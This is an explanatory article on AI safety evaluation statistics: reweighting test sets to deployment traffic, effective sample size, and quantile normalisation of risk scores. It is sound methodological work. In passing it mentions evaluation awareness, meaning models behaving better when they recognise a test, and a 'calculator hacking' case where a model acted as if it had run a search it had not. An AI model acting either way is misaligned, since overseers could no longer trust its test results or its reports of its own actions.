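# Matching evaluation inputs to deployment traffic, and what happens to rare dangerous inputs

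## What it means to match an evaluation to real use

Before a company releases an AI model, it tests the model on a chosen collection of inputs, called the evaluation set, and reports how often the replies were acceptable. The inputs the model receives after release, from people and from software that calls it, are its deployment traffic. The two rarely have the same mix of inputs. An evaluation set may consist entirely of requests for dangerous or abusive material, while a chatbot user may only want help with an email. Distribution matching is any procedure that gives the evaluation inputs, or quantities measured on them, the distribution they have in deployment traffic. The aim is transfer, the degree to which an evaluation result predicts the corresponding rate in deployment, or at least whether that rate will go up or down.

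OpenAI tested GPT-5, a language model it released in August 2025, on a "standard" set of requests for disallowed content and reported that its recent models were close to perfect. The score estimates how often the model stays within policy on requests of that kind, in the proportions in which OpenAI collected them. To estimate how many of the model's replies to real users break the policy, one would also need to know how often users make such requests and whether they word them the way the test does.

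OpenAI has since moved to a harder set, built from real conversations where its existing models gave poor replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a harassment score of 0.822 on these challenging prompts, so nearly 18% of the replies were unsafe. In the same document, OpenAI estimates that harassment violations would appear in about 0.056% of conversation turns on representative traffic, a rate roughly 320 times lower. Both numbers can be right because they are averages over different inputs.

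A hard set can also fail to predict the direction of a change. On sexual content, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports 0.948 for the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, against 0.944 for GPT-5.5, which is at most a slight improvement. But the forecast for real use rises from 0.05% of turns to 0.07%. That rise is a prediction rather than a count from after release, and OpenAI called it significant at a loose threshold (10%, with no correction for testing many categories at once). It is therefore weak evidence that the hard-set scores moved in the wrong direction, though nobody could have worked out the forecast from those scores.

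### The failure rate as a sum

For each possible input x, let p(x) be how often x occurs in deployment traffic, and let f(x) be the chance that the model's reply to x is a failure. The deployment failure rate is then

failure rate = Σ p(x) × f(x)

with one term for every input. An evaluation computes a similar sum, but with the frequencies of its own set, q(x), in place of p(x), and with f(x) as the evaluator happened to measure it.

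As a hypothetical example, suppose one message in 1,000 asks for abuse aimed at a named person, the model complies with 5% of those requests, and it produces abuse unprompted in 0.01% of its other replies. The deployment failure rate is then 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.015%. An evaluation set with equal numbers of abusive and ordinary requests would give about 2.5%, some 170 times too high, even if the evaluator measured both rates exactly. Two thirds of the real failures would come from ordinary messages, which an evaluation set made up only of abusive requests would leave out.

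Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, apply the same multiplication to whole categories of request. For each category in the AIR 2024 benchmark, they take the share of requests that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, did not refuse and multiply it by the category's frequency in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

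| Category | Not refused on the benchmark | Share of WildChat queries | Product, per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

(The last column is the plain product of the two before it. The paper prints different figures for violence and sexual content, which do not follow from its own inputs and seem to have changed places.)

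Violence has the highest failure rate on the benchmark. Multiplying each category's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request makes sexual content about six times worse than violence, because people ask for it much more often. These estimates are rough because they assume that the model refuses real queries in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark prompts, and that every reply other than a refusal is a failure. Either assumption could be wrong for a user who is writing a romance novel, for example.

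### Two ways for the sum to go wrong

The first way an evaluation can fail to match real use is by having the wrong frequencies of inputs. If the evaluation set and the deployment traffic differ only in how often each input occurs, and the model would behave identically on any given input in either place, statisticians call the difference covariate shift. This is the easier kind of error to correct. An evaluator can multiply each result by an importance weight (how common the input is in deployment divided by how common it is in the evaluation set), provided the set contains some of every kind of input that matters.

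The other way is to measure f(x) under conditions that differ from deployment. Developers often put a model inside a scaffold, which is software that splits up a task, sends the parts to the model and assembles the answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran existing safety benchmarks both directly and through scaffolds, and found about one additional failure for every 14 cases run through a scaffold. The questions were the same, so reweighting the direct results could not have recovered the difference. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested, can also make f(x) differ between evaluation and deployment if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

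Which factor to blame depends partly on what counts as the input. A scaffold changes the text that reaches the model, so someone who defines the input as all of that text would call this a shift in frequencies. Evaluators therefore need to fix the definition before comparing anything. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) define the input as the conversation so far, and they forecast failure rates by having an unreleased model continue recorded conversations. They separate error from a change in conversations from error due to a test environment unlike the production one. The environment accounted for most of their largest errors, so an evaluator can have nearly the right inputs and still get a badly wrong rate.

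### Rare inputs, rare outputs and high stakes

A term in the sum can be small because p(x) is small or because f(x) is small. A rare input is one that seldom occurs in deployment traffic, whatever the model does with it. A rare output is a reply that the model seldom gives to a particular input, even if that input is common. The elicitation probability of a behaviour is the chance that one sampled reply to a given input shows it, so a rare output has a low elicitation probability.

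An input that arrives once in a million messages and always produces a failure contributes one failure per million messages. So does an input that arrives once in a hundred messages and produces a failure once in 10,000 replies, but the two require different searches. The first input is hard to think of or come across, though a single reply is enough to show the failure once the evaluator has it. The evaluator probably has the second input already and must sample thousands of replies to see a failure.

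Most benchmarks sample only a few replies per prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) imitated this practice by sampling three. Even for a model with a comparatively high failure rate, about two thirds of the prompts produced no failure. With so few replies, a prompt that fails occasionally can look the same as one that never fails. For example, a prompt with a 5% chance of producing a failure on each reply will produce none in three replies about 86% of the time.

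*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) samples each prompt far more often, with 9,000 replies per model over 90 prompts. It multiplies the average failure rate by an expected number of queries to get an expected number of incidents, and finds that models with similar benchmark scores can differ substantially on this measure. The repeated sampling improves the estimate of f(x). However, the average gives each of the 90 prompts equal weight, so the forecast assumes that users send those prompts, or others just like them, in equal numbers.

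The sum doesn't account for how bad each failure is, so a low failure rate can hide a serious problem if the few failures are very harmful. An input is high-stakes if a failure on it would do great harm, whether the input is rare or common. For example, questions about the dose of a household medicine are common and high-stakes, while requests for limericks in a little-spoken language are rare and harmless. Safety engineers account for severity by multiplying it by likelihood, and Yu and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI benchmarks. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguish between levels of severity.

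### Testing for frequency and testing for the worst case

Williams and colleagues note that evaluations before release usually serve two goals at once. One is to learn what failures a model will show in use and how often. The other is to see how it behaves under stress, in situations that users will hardly ever create. Meeting the first goal requires estimating the sum, or part of it. Meeting the second requires estimating something closer to a maximum, or the worst reply anyone could get from the model, however unlikely the request.

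An evaluation set for the second goal is deliberately unrepresentative. OpenAI forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. A tester who drew 10,000 turns at random would expect less than one violation, which is too few to study, compare between models or train against. The same number of prompts, chosen because earlier models handled them badly, might produce hundreds of violations.

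Testing for the worst case also affects how the model is scored. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker repeatedly tries to persuade the model to give unsafe help, adapting to its answers. The model succeeds only if it resists every attempt, so its score can fall but not rise as the attacker gets more attempts. This is a sensible way to measure resistance to a determined person, but the score does not correspond to a failure rate in ordinary traffic.

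Choosing prompts for their difficulty can bias comparisons between models. The same system card includes a fixed set of attacks that OpenAI generated to break its past models, and it describes the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on that set as expected. A newer model may do better on such a set partly because the attacks were not selected for success against it.

Representative inputs can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. One example is "calculator hacking", found in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, in which a model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Someone writing dangerous prompts would be unlikely to write a test for this.

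### How far benchmarks are from ordinary chat

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, tried to measure the gap between evaluation inputs and real use directly. The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, published by APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, first using distinctive words and then using a small neural network that represents the meaning of sentences. Similarity among the benchmark prompts was 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second. Similarity between the benchmark prompts and the chat queries was about a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

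The finding is believable but limited. Any collection on a narrow subject will resemble itself more than it resembles a varied one, so a fairer comparison for the 0.057 would be how similar chat queries are to each other. By two other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the chat queries, which does not fit a simple division between benchmarks and real use. Similarity of wording also bears only on p(x), so it cannot show whether a model fails more often on one kind of text than another.

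Kaur's most important caveat is that ordinary chat does not represent all deployment traffic, which also includes deliberate attempts at misuse, such as requests in disguise, in code or in other languages. A benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary chat and still resemble these attempts, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

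Evaluators need to define "real use" before they can match an evaluation to it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with automated cars. A company whose cars drive more miles will report more crashes, so measuring risk requires dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven. Even then, the rate describes only the roads and weather in which those cars drove. Likewise, the rates that Williams and colleagues report describe only a slice of ChatGPT traffic that excludes business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who do not share their data.

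### Four ways of matching

Once evaluators have settled on a target, they have four main ways to bring an evaluation closer to it.

- **Reweighting** keeps the existing examples and counts each one more or less heavily, according to how common inputs like it are in deployment.
- **Normalising values** keeps the examples too, but replaces a number measured on each of them, such as a risk score, with the number that holds the same rank in deployment traffic.
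- **Replaying traffic** starts from recorded conversations and has the new model write the next reply.
- **Rewriting prompts** edits artificial test prompts until they look like messages from real users, mainly so that the model is less likely to recognise the test.

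## Reweighting an existing evaluation set

An evaluator who has already run a model on a set of prompts can sometimes estimate its failure rate in deployment by reweighting the results, without collecting new prompts. Suppose borderline requests make up 40% of the set but only 1% of real traffic. The evaluator can give each borderline result less weight and each ordinary result more, so that borderline requests account for 1% of the total weight. Polling companies make a similar adjustment when too few young people answer a survey.

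### Deriving the estimate

The deployment failure rate is Σ p(x) × f(x), the frequency of each input in traffic times the chance of a failure on it. The evaluation set has its own frequencies, q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged, as long as q(x) isn't zero:

Σ p(x) × f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the evaluation set, and the ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w(x). If the evaluator has n prompts, and records a result y of 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable reply, the estimate is

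estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × yᵢ

Statisticians call this importance sampling. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes its many uses, mostly in training models rather than testing them.

A common variant, the self-normalised estimate, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

estimated rate = Σ wᵢ × yᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The self-normalized estimate works even if the evaluator knows the weights only up to a constant factor. It also never gives a failure rate above 100%, which the plain estimate can do if the model fails on several heavily weighted prompts. It is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the set grows.

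### When the estimate is right

Weighting corrects only for covariate shift, so f(x) must be the same in the test as in deployment. This condition can fail if the test environment differs from production. For example, Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the test environment had been identical to production. They replayed conversations rather than weighting a fixed set, but a weighted set run in the same environment would presumably have had the same problem.

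The other condition is overlap, which means that every kind of input in the traffic must also occur in the evaluation set. Reweighting only changes how much each collected result counts, so it can't correct for kinds of input that were never tested. If a fraction m of traffic has no counterpart in the set, and the failure rate on the rest is R, the true overall rate lies between (1 − m) × R and (1 − m) × R + m. With 5% of traffic missing and a rate of 0.2% on the rest, the range is 0.19% to 5.19%.

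The self-normalised estimate would still be 0.2% in this case, which assumes that the model fails as often on the missing inputs as on the others. The average weight can show that inputs are missing. Accurate weights should average about 1 over an evaluation set that covers all traffic, and about 0.95 if 5% of traffic is missing. However, many methods of estimating weights rescale them to average 1, which hides the gap.

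### What happens to the dangerous prompts

Suppose an evaluation set has 1,000 prompts, sorted into three groups, or strata. The evaluator knows what share of real traffic each stratum makes up.

| Stratum | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of traffic | Weight per prompt | Contribution to weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 98.999% | 1.98 | 0.198% |
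| Borderline | 400 | 8 | 2% | 1% | 0.025 | 0.020% |
| Dangerous | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.001% | 0.0001 | 0.0001% |

Each stratum's weight is its share of traffic divided by its share of the evaluation set. For ordinary prompts, that is 0.98999 / 0.5, or about 1.98. The weighted failure rate is the sum of each stratum's share of traffic times its failure rate. The raw failure rate is 19 out of 1,000, or 1.9%, and the weighted rate is about 0.218%.

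Suppose a new version of the model fails on 20 of the dangerous prompts instead of 10. The raw failure rate rises noticeably, to 2.9%, but the weighted rate rises only from 0.2181% to 0.2182%, because a failure on an ordinary prompt counts about 19,800 times as much as a failure on a dangerous one.

This calculation is correct. If one message in 100,000 is a dangerous request, doubling the failure rate on those requests adds only one failure per million messages. But a developer who looked only at the weighted rate could unknowingly release a model that is twice as likely to help with a dangerous request.

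The weighted rate is also uncertain, because about 91% of it comes from a single failure on an ordinary prompt. If a second grader judged that reply acceptable, the estimate would fall from 0.218% to 0.020%. If one more ordinary prompt had failed, it would have been 0.416%. One failure in 500 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.005% to 1.1% for the true rate, so an evaluator who wants a good estimate of the overall rate needs many more ordinary prompts.

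### Effective sample size

Uneven weights make an estimate noisier, because fewer results determine the answer. The effective sample size measures this loss. Let vᵢ be each weight divided by the sum of all the weights, so that the vᵢ add up to 1. If the results vary independently and by the same amount, with variance s², the weighted average has variance s² × Σ vᵢ². A plain average of m results has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

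effective sample size = 1 / Σ vᵢ² = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

When all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is n. Suppose instead that 10 of 1,000 items stand for half of the traffic and the other 990 stand for the other half. Each of the 10 carries 5% of the total weight, and each of the 990 carries about 0.05%. The sum of the squared weights is 10 × 0.05² + 990 × 0.000505², or about 0.0253, so the effective sample size is 1/0.0253, or about 40.

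If the failure rate were 10%, the margin of error would be about ±9 percentage points, compared with ±2 points for 1,000 equally weighted items. Labeling errors would also have a larger effect. Mislabeling one of the 10 heavily weighted items would move the score by 5 points, compared with 0.1 points in an unweighted set.

The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it can miss a problem that depends on the results. The set with 100 dangerous prompts has an effective sample size of about 510, which seems large enough, but one failure accounted for nine tenths of its weighted failure rate. It also helps to check how much of an estimate comes from its few most influential failures.

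Evaluators can reduce the noise by capping the largest weights, but this changes what they are estimating. The 10 heavy items each have a weight of 50, and the rest each have a weight of about 0.5. Capping the weights at 10 would raise the effective sample size from 40 to about 290. But the 10 items would then represent a sixth of the traffic instead of half, so the result would describe a different mix of inputs from the deployment's. Kimura and Hino describe gentler adjustments that have the same drawback, such as raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1.

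Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, propose a way to recover some precision without distorting the mix. They assume that an evaluator has reliable labels for only some of the prompts, because experts are expensive, but has a cheap signal for all of them, such as a score from another language model. Their method starts with the weighted average of the reliable labels, then compares the weighted average of the score on the labelled prompts with its average on the whole set. If the labelled prompts happen to have unusually high scores, the average of the reliable labels is probably too high as well, so the method lowers it.

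A consistent bias in the cheap score cancels because it appears in both averages. The method can't fix missing inputs or changed behaviour, though, and Zhang and colleagues assume neither occurs. They derive the deployment-weighted version only in theory. Their experiments test a related estimator that measures accuracy separately for each kind of question.

### Where the weights come from

The discussion so far has assumed that the traffic shares are known. An evaluator can estimate them by sorting a sample of real messages into strata and counting the messages in each. This is straightforward for common strata but difficult for rare ones. A dangerous stratum that makes up 0.001% of traffic will appear about ten times in a million messages. If the sorting program wrongly labels one in 1,000 ordinary messages as dangerous, that stratum will look about 100 times as common as it is.

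Weighting by stratum is also crude because it assumes the 500 ordinary prompts are typical of ordinary traffic, which may be false if the evaluator invented them. Giving each prompt its own weight would be better, but p(x) and q(x) mean little for exact texts because most long messages occur only once.

One solution is to train a classifier to tell the two sources apart. The evaluator mixes evaluation prompts with real messages, and trains a model to output c(x), the probability that a text x came from deployment. By Bayes' rule, the weight is

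w(x) = [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] × (number of evaluation prompts / number of real messages)

where both numbers refer to the training data. With equal numbers of each, a prompt that the classifier gives an 80% chance of being a real message gets a weight of 4, and one that it gives a 20% chance gets a weight of 0.25.

This works best when the two sources are hard to distinguish, which is rarely the case with text. People writing test prompts tend to use full sentences and state the request completely, while users make typos and refer to things they said earlier. A good classifier will detect these differences and assign nearly all the evaluation prompts a weight close to zero. The few that look like chat will then dominate the estimate, even if typos have nothing to do with how the model fails. Kimura and Hino note that estimates of such ratios become much less accurate as the two distributions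 become more different.

Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *MANDOLINE*, give a small mathematical example with two features, only one of which affects the model's accuracy. The irrelevant feature is always positive in the test data and always negative in deployment. Weighting on both features gives an estimated accuracy of zero, regardless of the true accuracy, because no test item has a counterpart in deployment. Weighting on the relevant feature alone gives the correct accuracy.

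The Mandoline method has the user choose the relevant features by writing yes-or-no tests, called slicing functions. A test might check whether a film review contains the word "not" or whether a comment mentions a particular group of people. The software applies the tests to both the labelled test data and an unlabelled sample from deployment. The weights depend only on the answers, so two texts with the same answers get the same weight.

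Twenty such tests give more than a million combinations of answers, too many to count one by one. Mandoline therefore fits a simpler statistical model, with one parameter for each test and one for each pair of tests that the user marks as related. The user can also specify how reliable each test is, and the model then adjusts for that test's mistakes.

Chen and colleagues report errors up to three times smaller than those of standard weighting when the slices fully captured the difference between the two sources, and up to two times smaller when the slices were noisy and incomplete. These are best cases, on tasks such as sentiment classification. The method also relies on the user to identify the properties that differ between the two sources and affect failures. If the user misses one, such as conversation length, the estimate will be biased and the output will not show it.

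### Tests of weighting

The clearest demonstration that weighting works when its conditions hold comes from image recognition. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) estimated the accuracy of several older image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using at most a few hundred labels. To create a mismatch, they drew the labelled images unevenly, favouring those to which one of the classifiers gave a high probability of belonging to a particular class. They computed 90% confidence intervals with and without weights and checked how often the intervals contained the true accuracy.

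| Labelled images | Unweighted intervals containing the truth | Weighted intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 91% |
| 100 | 38% | 92% |
| 200 | 24% | 92% |
| 500 | 16% | 93% |

As the number of labels grows, the unweighted intervals become less likely to contain the true accuracy, because they narrow around the accuracy for the wrong mix of images. An evaluator with a large but unrepresentative set can therefore be very confident in a wrong estimate.

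However, this was an easy test for weighting. The researchers created the mismatch themselves, so they could compute the weights from the known probability of picking each image. An image classifier also behaves the same way wherever it runs. A chatbot's developer has to estimate the weights from text, and the chatbot can behave differently depending on where it runs.

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, tried weighting on four versions of CodeLlama, an older family of language models for writing code. They used results from one collection of programming problems to predict the average score on another, and vice versa. The score was CodeBLEU, which measures how closely generated code resembles a reference solution. To get the weights, they converted each prompt into a list of numbers with a small language model, fitted a neural network to each collection,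 and took the ratio of the probabilities that the two networks assigned to each prompt. The predictions were off by about 1.1 percentage points on average.

The two collections may have been easy to predict from each other, which would make this result less impressive. The paper's results tables don't include the plain, unweighted average, but several of the rival methods have errors that are equal in size and opposite in sign in the two directions. For the smallest model, linear regression is 0.5 points too low in one direction and 0.5 points too high in the other. This is what one would see if those methods had returned the average of the collection they started from. If they did, the unweighted average would have had an average error of about 1.7 points, and weighting reduced it by only 0.6 points. The result also depended heavily on how Shi and colleagues estimated the weights. With a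 Gaussian mixture, a standard statistical model, the average error was around 30 points.

Neither experiment involved deployment. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a language model's reweighted evaluation results with failure rates measured after release. The case for weighting chatbot evaluations therefore rests on the mathematics and on evidence from easier problems.

### Weighting categories by how common they are

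The simplest form of weighting uses a benchmark's own categories as strata. Yu and colleagues did this with the AIR 2024 benchmark, multiplying each category's failure rate by the category's frequency in WildChat. Their appendix applies the calculation to 20 models, all now old.

The appendix lists Claude 3 Haiku's failure rates as 19.4% for sexual content and 15.2% for violence, the reverse of the main text. The appendix is probably correct, because its products follow from its inputs. On its figures, sexual content would account for about 1,150 failures per 100,000 queries and violence for about 120, a ratio of nearly ten rather than the six implied by the main text's rates.

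For some other models, the weighting does reverse the order of the categories. DBRX Instruct, for example, failed to refuse 84% of the violent requests and 62% of the sexual ones. But WildChat users ask for sexual content about seven and a half times as often as violent content, so sexual content is more than five times as common among the expected failures.

Yu and colleagues' claim that the adjustment preserves the ranking of models holds within a category, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but not for the total. On a plain average of the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refuses slightly more often than the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, at 85% against 83%. After weighting, Opus has more total failures, at about 2,000 per 100,000 queries against 1,370 for Llama, because it is more permissive about sexual content, which dominates the total. Whether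 that makes Opus less safe depends on how harmful one considers erotica written by a chatbot.

These totals shouldn't be taken as forecasts. WildChat is a sample of people who agreed to share their conversations, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it is biased. They aim to show only that even rough frequencies can change how a benchmark result looks.

In a newer example, Yu and colleagues estimate how often American teenagers receive inadequate replies when they discuss their mental health with a chatbot. They combine test results with survey data on how common each problem is, how many teenagers use each product and how severe each scenario is. For conversations about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of cases. But the estimated burden of harm is 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because the paper assigns ChatGPT 59% of the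 teenage users and Claude 3%. Divided by the number of conversations, the burden is lower for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 0.34 per conversation compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5. This rate is more useful than the total to a parent choosing between the two products, though a public health official might care about the total.

The main objection to weighting by prevalence is that it doesn't account for severity. Yu and colleagues make this point themselves, noting that twice as many failures on requests about extremism could do far more than twice the damage. They recommend multiplying by severity as well, which requires putting a number on each kind of harm.

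A more modest option is to publish the weighted rate alongside the others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmarks include a deployment-weighted score for a few typical settings next to the usual average, a measure of how much results vary between tasks, and a separate test for rare, serious failures. For the set of 1,000 prompts, the published results would include both the 10% failure rate on dangerous requests and the weighted rate of 0.218%. A developer would then see that the failure rate on dangerous requests had doubled to 20% in the new version, even though the weighted rate had hardly changed.

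## Quantile normalisation and what it does to single examples

Quantile normalisation changes the values measured on the evaluation set so that they have the same distribution as the values in deployment traffic, however different the two distributions were before. Unlike reweighting, it counts every example equally. It replaces the lowest value in the evaluation set with the lowest value in the traffic, the middle value with the middle value, and so on.

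### How the method works

Suppose a classifier gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1, and an evaluator has scores for an evaluation set and for an equally large sample of traffic. The evaluator then takes three steps:

1. Sort the evaluation scores and note the rank of each.
2. Sort the traffic scores.
3. Replace each evaluation score with the traffic score of the same rank.

As a formula, the new score is

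x′ = F_deploy⁻¹(F_eval(x))

Here F_eval(x) is the share of evaluation scores at or below x. F_deploy⁻¹ is the inverse distribution function of the traffic, which turns a share back into a score. For example, F_deploy⁻¹(0.8) is the lowest score that has at least 80% of the traffic at or below it.

The table applies this to five prompts and a traffic sample with scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10.

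| Prompt | Original score | Share of evaluation scores at or below it | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 20% | 0.01 |
| B | 0.20 | 40% | 0.01 |
| C | 0.50 | 60% | 0.02 |
| D | 0.80 | 80% | 0.03 |
| E | 0.95 | 100% | 0.10 |

If the developer's monitoring software raises an alert for scores above 0.6, prompts D and E would have triggered it with their original scores, but none of the five prompts does with the new scores. Normalisation changes the scores and not the prompts, so if prompt E is a request for instructions on poisoning someone, it is still that request with a score of 0.10.

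Quantile normalisation can also make a harmless prompt look dangerous. If five harmless prompts have scores from 0.01 to 0.05, and a traffic sample has scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95, normalisation raises the 0.05 to 0.95. That prompt then triggers an alert only because it had the highest score in a harmless batch.

In both cases the traffic sample determines the number of alerts. If one in five traffic scores is above 0.6, then one in five evaluation prompts will score above 0.6 after normalisation, whichever prompts the evaluator chose. The evaluator therefore learns nothing new by counting the alerts.

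When the two sets differ in size, the result also depends on how the software converts ranks to shares. With five prompts and a million traffic messages, the formula above gives prompt E a share of 100%, so E receives the highest score among the million messages. Another common formula, (rank − 0.5)/n, gives E a share of 90%, so E receives the score at the traffic's 90th percentile. The highest score could easily trigger an alert, while the 90th-percentile score probably belongs to an ordinary message, such as a request for help with an email.

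### What changes and what stays the same

Quantile normalisation can change any number attached to a prompt, such as a risk score, a judge's mark or a length, but it doesn't change the prompt or the model's reply. If normalising a list of prompt lengths gives a 400-word prompt a recorded length of 12 words, the model still reads 400 words. In the sum Σ p(x) × f(x), it changes neither p(x), how often an input occurs, nor f(x), how often the model fails on it.

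Quantile normalisation can, however, attribute a failure to the wrong kind of input. Suppose the model fails only on prompt E, which has an original risk score of 0.95. Normalisation changes that score to 0.10, the same score as a fifth of the traffic sample. Someone who used the new scores to estimate the failure rate at each level of risk would conclude that the model fails on fairly mild, common requests.

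Quantile normalisation also differs from choosing prompts until their score histogram looks like the traffic's. Choosing prompts reweights them on one feature, because a dropped prompt has an importance weight of zero. The remaining prompts keep their true scores. In the example, 0.10 is the only score that appears in both lists, so an evaluator choosing matching prompts would keep only prompt A. The evaluator would then notice that four fifths of the traffic sample had no counterpart in the evaluation set. Quantile normalisation hides this gap by giving every prompt a score from the traffic.

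What survives is the order of the prompts, apart from ties. Prompts A and B end up equal because 0.01 appears twice in the traffic sample. If ties don't interfere, a team that sends its riskiest 1% of prompts to human reviewers will pick the same prompts before and after normalisation. Several other kinds of information are lost:

- The absolute level of a score, as when 0.95 becomes 0.10.
- The spacing between scores. Prompts D and E were 0.15 apart and are now 0.07 apart, while the gap between A and B has gone.
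- Relations between features. If an evaluator normalises risk and length separately, the risky prompts can end up with lengths that risky messages never have in real traffic.
- Values beyond the reference sample. If 10,000 traffic messages include no score above 0.7, the normalised evaluation set won't either, though the next 10,000 messages might. (Methods for forecasting the worst inputs extrapolate from the highest values instead.)

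### The method's origin in genetics

Statisticians developed quantile normalisation for microarrays, chips that carry many thousands of short strands of DNA called probes. Genetic material from a tissue sample sticks to the probes, and the brightness of each spot indicates how active a gene is. Two chips can give different readings for the same tissue, for instance because the laboratory prepared the samples differently or used different scanners. *A comparison of normalization methods for high density oligonucleotide array data* (Bolstad, Irizarry and colleagues, 2003) calls such differences "obscuring variation" and contrasts them with "interesting variation", such as a difference between healthy and diseased tissue.

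This version of the algorithm uses no outside reference distribution. The readings from each chip form a column of numbers. The software sorts every column, replaces the numbers in each row with the row's average, and then puts each column back in its original order. All the chips then have the same distribution, which is an average of the original ones.

Bolstad and colleagues tested quantile normalisation on groups of five chips that had measured the same tissue sample, so any difference between chips had to be noise. Normalisation reduced the differences at every level of brightness. It also did slightly better than two more complicated methods and ran faster. According to the review *Making Informed Choices about Microarray Data Analysis*, quantile normalisation became the default in a widely used software package.

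Bolstad and colleagues warned in their 2003 paper that forcing the quantiles to be equal could give a probe in the tails of the distribution the same value on every chip. They hadn't found this to be a problem in practice, because researchers combine several probes to measure each gene. That reassurance doesn't carry over to a safety evaluation, where an evaluator may have only one risk score for each prompt and the prompts in the upper tail matter most.

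The main criticism is that the method assumes every chip should have the same distribution. In the following hypothetical example, disease makes gene A ten times as active and does not affect the other three genes.

| Gene | Healthy, raw | Diseased, raw | Healthy, normalised | Diseased, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 1.5 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
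| D | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |

Normalisation shrinks the increase in gene A from 9 to 5.5 and makes the other three genes seem less active, although their activity did not change. The effect is negligible on a real chip with thousands of genes where only a handful change, but it becomes serious when many genes change in the same direction.

Hicks and Irizarry (2015), in *quantro*, measured this effect by simulating 450,000 sites on the genome and looking for those that differed between two groups. When 1% of the sites really differed, quantile normalisation produced 873 false discoveries, the same number as a procedure that first tested whether normalisation was appropriate. When 10% differed, it produced 6,583, compared with 4,887 for the procedure with the test.

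Hicks and Irizarry's test compares how much the distributions vary between groups with how much they vary within them. It found no significant difference between lung cells from smokers, non-smokers and people with asthma, so normalising those samples would be reasonable. It found a clear difference between brain and liver tissue (p = 0.004). But as they point out, the data alone can't show whether such a difference comes from the tissue or from the equipment.

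An evaluation set and a sample of traffic usually have different distributions of risk scores. Much of that difference is real, because the evaluator included dangerous prompts on purpose, and quantile normalisation would erase it.

### When the measuring scale has shifted

Quantile normalisation is justified when the inputs have the same true distribution on both sides and only the measuring scale differs. Suppose each message has a true risk t. The classifier used on the traffic reports t itself, but the one used on the evaluation set reports h(t), where h is some unknown increasing function. If true risks have the same distribution in both sets, the share of evaluation scores at or below h(t) equals the share of traffic scores at or below t. In symbols,

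F_eval(h(t)) = F_deploy(t), so F_deploy⁻¹(F_eval(h(t))) = t

The method then recovers the true risk of every message without anyone working out h. But if the evaluation set really contains more dangerous prompts, the first equation is false and the method makes those prompts look safer than they are.

An evaluator can check whether the scale has changed by scoring the same texts with both classifiers. If the scores differ, the evaluator can work out a correction from those texts and apply it to the whole evaluation set. A dangerous prompt would keep a high score, because the correction would not depend on what else the evaluation set contains.

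In genetics, Calza, Valentini and Pawitan (2008) propose a similar remedy, which is to base the correction on the genes that vary least between chips. Their paper, *Normalization of oligonucleotide arrays based on the least-variant set of genes*, describes an experiment in which all the existing normalisation methods failed because more genes had changed in one direction than in the other.

### Correcting the marks of model judges

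Many evaluators use a language model instead of a person to mark replies. The model may give higher marks than people do, or fewer marks at the ends of the scale. Quantile normalisation suits this case well because a person and a model can mark the same replies, so any difference in the distribution of marks must come from the markers.

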